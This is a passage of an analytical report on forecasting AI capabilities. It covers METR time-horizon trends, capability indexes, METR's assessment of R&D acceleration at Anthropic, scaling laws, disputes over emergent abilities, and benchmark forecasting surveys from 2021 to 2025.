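| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 87 hours |

The three forecasts use the same measure, tasks and kind of line, and differ only in the first year of data, yet the highest is almost five times the lowest. Changing the tasks had a smaller effect. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

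Each starting year had reasonable arguments for it. A longer record averages out more noise, while a recent one is more likely to reflect current methods. *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepted that the fast trend was real but predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. On this view, companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Once this training took up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it could no longer grow so much faster than the rest of those budgets.

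The fastest trend, the one since 2024, best predicted the next few months. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1. From there, the trend since 2024 reaches 16 hours in mid-April 2026, the trend since 2023 in mid-June, and the trend since 2019 at the start of October. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview by 7 April, and METR later estimated its time horizon at above 16 hours. This supports the recent trend, although the lead time was less than five months.

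The forecasts for a full year may never get a proper test. All three are above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

### Beyond the longest tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR's public record of time horizons stopped after Mythos Preview in May. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the tasks could still show whether another model was much more capable, but could not measure capability precisely enough for extrapolation.

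Before METR released its result, several analysts estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon from its scores on other tests. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) related a general ability score to METR's measurements and estimated 16 hours. Todd used the correlation with Anthropic's own capability index and estimated about 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and estimated 87 hours.

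These estimates differed by a factor of more than five, even though the model already existed. Donahue's line accounted for nearly 98% of the variation across the 14 earlier reasoning models it was fitted to (R² = 0.977), but a close fit to past data does not guarantee accuracy beyond the range of that data. METR's result of more than 16 hours is weak evidence against the lowest estimate and does not distinguish between the other two.

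The ceiling also affects new trend lines. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, follows METR's practice of leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it removes only high values, so the fitted line will tend to be too flat if progress speeds up.

### Objections to the graph

METR's graph has many critics. Nguyen and Fithian list several, including Witkin (2026), and say that many of the objections concern whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number can describe a model's ability, and whether human completion times mean the same thing from task to task.

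METR's own results partly support the doubts about real work. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier decisions. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the levels differed greatly, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

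The human times are also open to question. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A "five-hour" time horizon therefore refers to work that takes a newcomer five hours but might take an experienced employee less than an hour.

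A constant error of this kind does not affect a forecast of growth. If every human time is five times too long, the model's time horizon is five times too long both now and next year, and the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about their long-range forecast. An error that changes with task length is more serious. METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates were double the true times while the times for short tasks were correct, a model moving from short tasks to long ones would appear to gain an extra doubling. The models with time horizons in this range are the newest ones, on which a one-year forecast depends most.

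Nguyen and Fithian's analysis partly supports METR's use of a single number. They estimated each model's ability directly from its pattern of successes, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's on its logarithmic scale. The graph may therefore track general skill at software tasks quite well even where its hours and minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same relationship will hold for tasks longer than the current ones. It is already weak in some other fields, such as video understanding, where METR found little correlation between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds.

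### The slope of the capability index

A capability index can keep rising after METR's tasks run out, because researchers can add harder benchmarks. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not fix the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every benchmark's steepness. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, to 0 and its steepness to 1. On this scale, which differs from the published ECI's, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

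The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The forecast for a year after GPT-5 is 3.20. The researchers also fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. On that line, a gain of 0.55 corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. The ends of the interval correspond to about fivefold and twelvefold growth a year.

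This narrow interval is valid only if a single slope describes the whole record. When the researchers allowed the slope to change once, they found 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, both outside the 95% interval for the single slope. A forecaster who used 0.55 would have been averaging the current trend with one that had already ended.

In terms of time horizons, the earlier slope corresponds to growth of about 3.7-fold a year and the later one to almost 13-fold. The earlier figure is close to METR's long-run trend, and the later one lies between its trends since 2023 and since 2024. This agreement is partly a result of using METR's data for the conversion. But the index covers many subjects besides software, so the acceleration was not limited to METR's tasks.

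Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster progress, although the estimated change came some months before the first of them. The researchers deliberately started their back-test at a bad moment for extrapolation, in September 2024, just before OpenAI introduced o1. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a new record in the following year was a reasoning model. The change would have been hard to confirm with a fixed rule, because the slope had increased by a factor of 1.95 and the researchers had set a factor of two as the threshold for declaring an acceleration.

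### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study at Anthropic allows a test of the newer slope over almost exactly one year. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

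The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period falls almost entirely within the faster trend Epoch had found. A forecaster who extended even that trend in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of Anthropic's gain over the next year.

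The error is smaller for the industry as a whole. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, so the same forecast would have captured about 70% of the gain. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Such errors look larger when expressed in hours. Suppose that time horizons had been growing eightfold a year. If the rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.4, they would grow about 18-fold in a year, and if it rises by a factor of 1.9, about 52-fold. A forecast of eightfold growth would then be too low by a factor of 2.3 or 6.5. These figures are only illustrations, since METR has no reliable measurements at that level.

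The estimate of 1.9 also depends on how METR analyzed the data, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The latest models affected the estimate too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. A forecast about public models would not have had to account for them yet.

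METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, or its view that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

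Anthropic's public statements had led outsiders to underestimate the acceleration. According to KSL, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

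Impressions from inside the company were less reliable than the index. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the measured rate of progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals' work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. The index is biased toward tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.

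### Which choice matters most

The table uses METR's doubling times to compare the sources of error directly. Each row shows how far apart two forecasts of the time horizon end up after one year if they start from the same value.

| What differs between the forecasts | Ratio of the higher forecast to the lower |
|---|---|
| Opposite ends of the 95% interval for the trend since 2019 (162 and 223 days) | 1.5 |
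| Old or new task set, for the trend since 2024 | 1.7 |
| Opposite ends of the 95% interval for the trend since 2023 (107 and 161 days) | 2.2 |
| Trend since 2019 or trend since 2024, on the new task set | 4.8 |

The choice of years matters more than everything else in the table, and a standard error does not account for it. A published interval of 162 to 223 days measures how well the data determine one trend, not whether that trend will continue, so a forecaster who gives only that interval will be overconfident.

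Extrapolating from recent years has predicted results nine to twelve months ahead to the right order of magnitude, and often within a factor of two. For forecasts starting in March 2025, METR's recent trend was much more accurate than its long-run trend. In the year that began in October 2025, the capability index rose faster than even its recent slope implied. These cases support starting from recent data and allowing a wider margin of error above the trend line than below it.

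But they all come from a period when progress sped up, when the steeper line will always look like the better forecast. The SWE-bench forecast for January 2026 was too high, even though progress was fast across many benchmarks. A forecaster therefore needs evidence besides the line to judge whether the recent rate will last.

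## Predicting a model's scores from its training

A company about to train a model has information that public trend lines lack. It knows how much computation and what data it plans to use, and it can test its plans on smaller models at low cost. Researchers use the results of such tests to fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it.

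### From small runs to a large one

Language models acquire much of their knowledge in *pretraining*, in which a model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better guesses. To predict a large model's score, researchers typically go through four steps:

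1. Train several small models by the same method, using different amounts of computation C, and measure each one's loss on text it has not seen.
2. Fit a curve to the losses, such as L(C) = aC^b + c. The exponent b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because text is never fully predictable.
3. Put the large run's planned computation into the formula to get its loss.
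4. Fit a second curve, from loss to the score on a task, and read off the large model's score.

Suppose three training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. The curve 2C^−0.1 + 1, where C is the number of units, passes through all three points. For a run with a million units, 10,000 times the largest of the three, it gives a loss of 1.50. The typical probability of the correct token would rise from about 10% in the 100-unit run to 22%.

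Most of the difficulty lies in predicting a model's score from its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as the pretraining data stay fixed. A company that improves its data therefore has to refit the curve that converts loss to score. Some researchers add an intermediate step, in which they predict the loss on the task's own answers and then convert that into accuracy, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

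### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known use of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was excluded from the training data. It based the prediction on models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate.

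OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. For each problem, it took the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). It then fitted a power law to the average of these logarithms, rather than to the percentage of problems solved. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at one problem and 10% at another, its mean pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

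OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. Leaving out the hardest problems matters more to a forecaster than that error, because a larger model might show a new ability on them. Small models almost never solve these problems, so their pass rates are too low to measure.

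Models had done worse on some tasks as they grew. In one, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet has lost or a bad one has won. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a lower score. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results but no advance predictions of them. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%.

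### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that loss falls predictably with scale while specific abilities can appear abruptly, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. It was the first paper to set out this point in full. Yudkowsky repeated the point more than four years later, in November 2026, when he objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear along OpenAI's smooth curve.

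Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got under 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than guessing, while the full 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues added that developers may not know about an ability until somebody happens to try the right input.

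A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model gets each digit of an answer right independently with probability p, it gets all n digits right with probability p^n. The table applies this to five-digit answers.

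| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers rises slowly at first and then sharply. The three researchers acknowledge that digits are not really independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic results had the shape that the formula implies. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the jump disappeared. A larger test set showed that even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

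Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully ruled out emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes jumps that remain under continuous measures. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce scores that fall into two separate groups. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly with scale, but a company that can afford only one large run cannot know which group its model's score will fall into.

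Even where the mirage explanation is right, it is of limited use to forecasters. People who use a model to add numbers or write programs need the whole answer to be right, so they care about the measure that jumps. A forecaster could predict the success rate for each step and use it to calculate the rate for the whole task, but small errors in the prediction compound. For a task with 20 independent steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives 12% for the whole task, and 95% gives 36%.

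Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because the steps used to calculate them weaken their correlation with training computation. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They began with the probability a model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. On one science benchmark, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. After they divided it by the total probability of the listed answers, as the scoring requires, only 40% of the questions had such a strong correlation. Converting the result into right or wrong lowered that percentage further.

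The wrong answers cause the loss of predictability. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4% and that of the most likely wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model has gone from right to wrong even though it has improved on the quantity that scaling laws predict. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict the probability of every wrong answer. The Brier score, which had smoothed away jumps in the mirage paper, did not restore the correlation.

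### How often the laws fit

Disputes about a few striking tasks don't show how common irregular results are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether each score improved linearly with a suitably transformed loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or had no trend.

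The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training text using a test of answering questions in conversation. The first collection seemed better than the second when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but an irregular one in another, which offered fewer answer choices.

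The 39% figure is the share of tasks with a good fit, so it doesn't show how large the forecasting errors would be. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports forecasting errors for 66 tasks. Ordinary S-shaped laws missed by 3.56 percentage points on average, and a neural network trained on the histories of many public models missed by 1.99. Errors can be small even where the laws fit badly, because a task without a trend may have scores that hardly change. The network uses scores from earlier in a model's training, so it cannot make a forecast before the run starts.

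Scores near zero are the hardest to extrapolate, because a row of zeros gives no slope. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving small models part of the solution. With half the words of a worked solution visible, models that otherwise solve almost none of a set of school word problems begin to solve some. The researchers vary the amount of help H and the logarithm of training computation C, and fit one S-shaped curve whose main term is

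σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃).

Because C and H are added, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone.

One test of the hint method used Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations, the method estimated the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many to within three points. The larger model solved 25.9% of the problems. An ordinary scaling law's estimate was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the law was also fitted to models trained with up to a tenth of the larger model's computation. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons use benchmarks on which some models in a family score zero and others do not,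 so the advantage is probably smaller on easier tests. The method also needs worked solutions, or a stronger model to supply the hints.

### Scores after reinforcement learning

When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams, its average score was about the same before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A law for pretraining therefore covered most of what those tests measured. Reasoning models, however, also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law that covers this stage. They replaced loss with the pass rate R on problems held back from training and fitted

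R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as computation increases. C_mid is the amount of computation at which a run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's preferred recipe, B was about 2, so a run has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

In the largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time and correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. A larger model followed its predicted curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. The fits also helped the team choose between methods, since some that looked better early in training had lower ceilings.

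These extrapolations extend to two or three times the computation, while OpenAI's extended to at least 1,000 times. Khatri and colleagues note that computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, so their tests span much less than one generation of models. Their experiments were mostly on mathematics, and the held-back problems came from the same set as the training problems. Scores on an outside mathematics contest generally rose too, but some runs with small batches of problems stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising. A curve that accurately predicts scores on a company's own test can therefore predict scores on a public benchmark poorly.

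The formula also assumes a particular starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that laws for pretraining take the model's later use as given, while laws for reinforcement learning take the pretrained model as given. It studies both stages together, using chess models trained first on human games and then with reinforcement learning. A developer planning next year's model has to predict the results of both stages, and errors in predicting the first carry over into predictions of the second.

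*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining computation if they do the later training well, without modeling the details of that training. These estimated limits had a calibration error of 2.2% on data not used to fit them. Most stayed stable over time, but the limit for mathematics kept rising. A forecaster could therefore have used an old limit for many subjects, but it would have been too low for mathematics, which developers were working hard to improve.

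van Adrichem and colleagues also applied hints to finished models, including several generations of Alibaba's Qwen. They predicted the largest members of a generation from the smaller ones, which had been through similar training. That is useful to a developer who has finished the small versions and not yet the large one. It is a different problem from predicting the next generation.

### Predicting a score from the task

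A forecaster may also want to predict models' scores on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written description of the task is enough to do this. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote a description of each test without its name or results, and asked other models to guess the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

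When GPT-5 predicted scores reported in 2025 papers, its average error was 14.8 points. Guessing the average score every time gave an average error of 23.0 points, so GPT-5's skill score was 0.36. In a small trial, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average, which gave them a skill score of 0.10. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder. An error of 15 points is too large to answer most questions about next year's scores, but Park and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide which benchmarks are worth building.

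A more detailed approach compares a task's demands with a model's abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scoring guides for abilities and kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which adopts most of them, has GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Researchers build a model's ability profile from its results on many rated questions, and use the ratings to predict whether it will succeed on a new question, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark.

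For a forecast a year ahead, this method has the same drawback as the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, because a model's profile is unknown until somebody tests the model. A forecaster could extrapolate each ability separately and then apply the predicted profile to a new test, but the result would depend on 18 trend lines, each of which could change slope.

### Missing inputs and changing recipes

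Outsiders can rarely use a developer's scaling laws. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. McCandlish acknowledged in his statement on METR's study, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

Anthropic has since begun to publish a little about how it makes its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the company argued in September that such knowledge makes it easier to relate inputs such as computation to capabilities. It reported, among other figures, that 6% of the computation for AI research and development in one July week went to safety work. This percentage does not give the total computation or the results of the small runs, both of which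 a forecaster would need to use a scaling law.

Even with complete access, a forecaster could not account for methods that nobody has thought of yet. When Khatri and colleagues switched one part of their model to more precise arithmetic, the estimated ceiling on its pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before the switch would have implied that no amount of computation could raise the pass rate above 0.52. That curve could have been exactly right for the old recipe and still have given a bad forecast for the company's next model. Small experiments can measure the effect of such a change, but only after somebody has thought of it.

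A developer can therefore predict the results of a run it is about to start much better than those of the run after it. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other companies would do the same. If developers published such predictions with a date and a named test, outsiders could score them without seeing the training recipe.

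## Surveys that asked for next year's benchmark scores

Outsiders have been predicting benchmark scores for specific dates since at least 2021. In a few surveys, organizers asked people to predict the best score on a given benchmark at a given date, then compared the answers with the results. These surveys are the most direct evidence on forecasts a year ahead, because the organizers fixed the lead time and the measure before anyone knew the outcome.

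### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU. The other two tested video recognition and how well image classifiers withstood deliberately misleading pictures.

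The forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. The other two forecasts were much closer. The video recognition score was two points above the prediction, and the image test score was four points below.

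The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google released on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters were wrong about what was possible either way, but whether their forecast was recorded as too high or too low, and by how much, depended on that release date.

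Weak incentives may have contributed, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid a team of experienced forecasters, who could choose any distribution, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50% even by then.

### The second year

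In July 2022 Steinhardt entered his own predictions for June 2023 and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He made them in a one-hour exercise with his research group. MATH scores had risen by 2.9 points a month, and at that rate they would reach 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, gains had usually slowed after a sudden jump, so the group cut the rate to 60% of what it had been and got 71%. Adding up the improvements that researchers could already see how to make, such as a better way of choosing among a model's answers, also gave about 71%. Steinhardt allowed for a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73%, closer to the 74% on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

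| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In log-odds, Steinhardt's forecasts were off by 0.17 on MATH and 0.33 on MMLU, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 0.82 and 1.12, respectively. Hypermind did nearly as well as Steinhardt on MATH but was off by 0.88 on MMLU. Its MMLU median was oddly low even at the time, because Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The two were Minerva, which did much better on science questions, and the model with the best overall score.

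In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Hypermind last and Metaculus slightly ahead of himself. He had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. He now thought experts could forecast well if they practiced and had to write down numbers, though he also suspected that those who volunteer forecasts are better than average.

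The second year was also easier to forecast, because the MATH score rose by only 0.8 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 in the first year. Some people had private information too. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, one Hypermind participant reported staying out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. GPT-4 then set the record that decided the question, so to a few people this question was about an existing model rather than future progress.

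### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A larger test began in late 2024, when some commentators were asking whether AI progress had stalled. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so respondents were forecasting 11 to 13 months ahead.

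The survey drew 421 respondents, mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which probably brought in some of their followers. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to surpass human workers at essentially everything by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents followed debates about AI risk closely, so their median forecast is weak evidence of what the average AI researcher expected.

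| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Best score by the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 62% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 45% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

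On each RE-Bench task, the starting program scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's scores above 1. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, the average of the organizers' estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer, untested models might have scored higher.

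The other outcomes have weaknesses too. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and it solved 32. Failing the missing task would have lowered the score only to 80%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome come from partly different tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the organizers accepted a score of 80.9%, higher than the 76.8% in Kaliaperumal's list of dated scores. The survey's forecast was too high by either figure, as was the trend line of Pimpale and colleagues, which gave 87% for almost the same date.

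### Comparison with "no change"

The table shows how far the median forecast and two versions of "no change" were from the outcome, in log-odds. RE-Bench has no log-odds figure, but on its own scale the median forecast missed by 0.03 and "no change" missed by 0.52.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | No change since the survey opened | No change since the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.55 (too high) | 1.24 | 0.95 |
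| Cybench | 1.03 (too low) | 2.14 | 1.72 |
| OSWorld | 0.57 (too low) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| FrontierMath | 0.03 (too low) | 3.52 | 0.78 |

The median forecast beat "no change" on every benchmark. Its average error was 0.54, compared with 1.39 for the harder version of the baseline, which gives a skill score of 0.61. The result for SWE-bench Verified depends on whether the starting point includes the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024. If it does, "no change" has an error of only 0.51 and narrowly beats the survey. Binksmith and colleagues excluded that score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem, and a programmer fixing real software has no answer key for picking the best attempt.

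A trend line would be a harder baseline to beat, but most of these benchmarks were too new to have one. OSWorld had two usable points, 12.2% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of the year. Extending that rise at the same rate in log-odds for another year gives about 54%. The median forecast of 60% was closer to the outcome, but both were too low.

### Starting values

The organizers told respondents to the Cybench question that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over 35%. The same gain over 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, which is 11 points below the actual result, whereas 62% was 20 points below.

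On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the starting value was too high. Someone who started from o3's 71.7% and predicted 88% was also expecting a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds. The same gain from 62%, the best score that counted, gives about 83%, close to the actual 80.9%.

These corrections assume that people forecast by adding a gain to the latest score, which many probably did not do. Based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were low partly because people focused on how hard the tasks were and ignored the trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but Anthropic published one. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for the test and that scores near the middle of the range rise quickly. Epoch AI finds these arguments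 sound and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models combined had solved only 87% of the problems.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 forecast after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The announcement had its largest effect on FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%.

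Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 10%, about 30 points below the eventual outcome. The state of the art passed 10% before the end of 2024. After the announcement, the median forecast was roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% looks like the survey's best forecast because it blended forecasts that were much too low with others that were somewhat too high, and it would have missed with a different mix of early and late respondents.

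In log-odds, the early group missed by about 1.8 and the late group by about 0.4. Between the two forecasts, the error from predicting "no change" also fell, from 3.5 to 0.8. Each group roughly halved the "no change" error, so the late group did better because it started from a more recent score. More than three-quarters of FrontierMath's log-odds gain over the whole period came with that one announcement.

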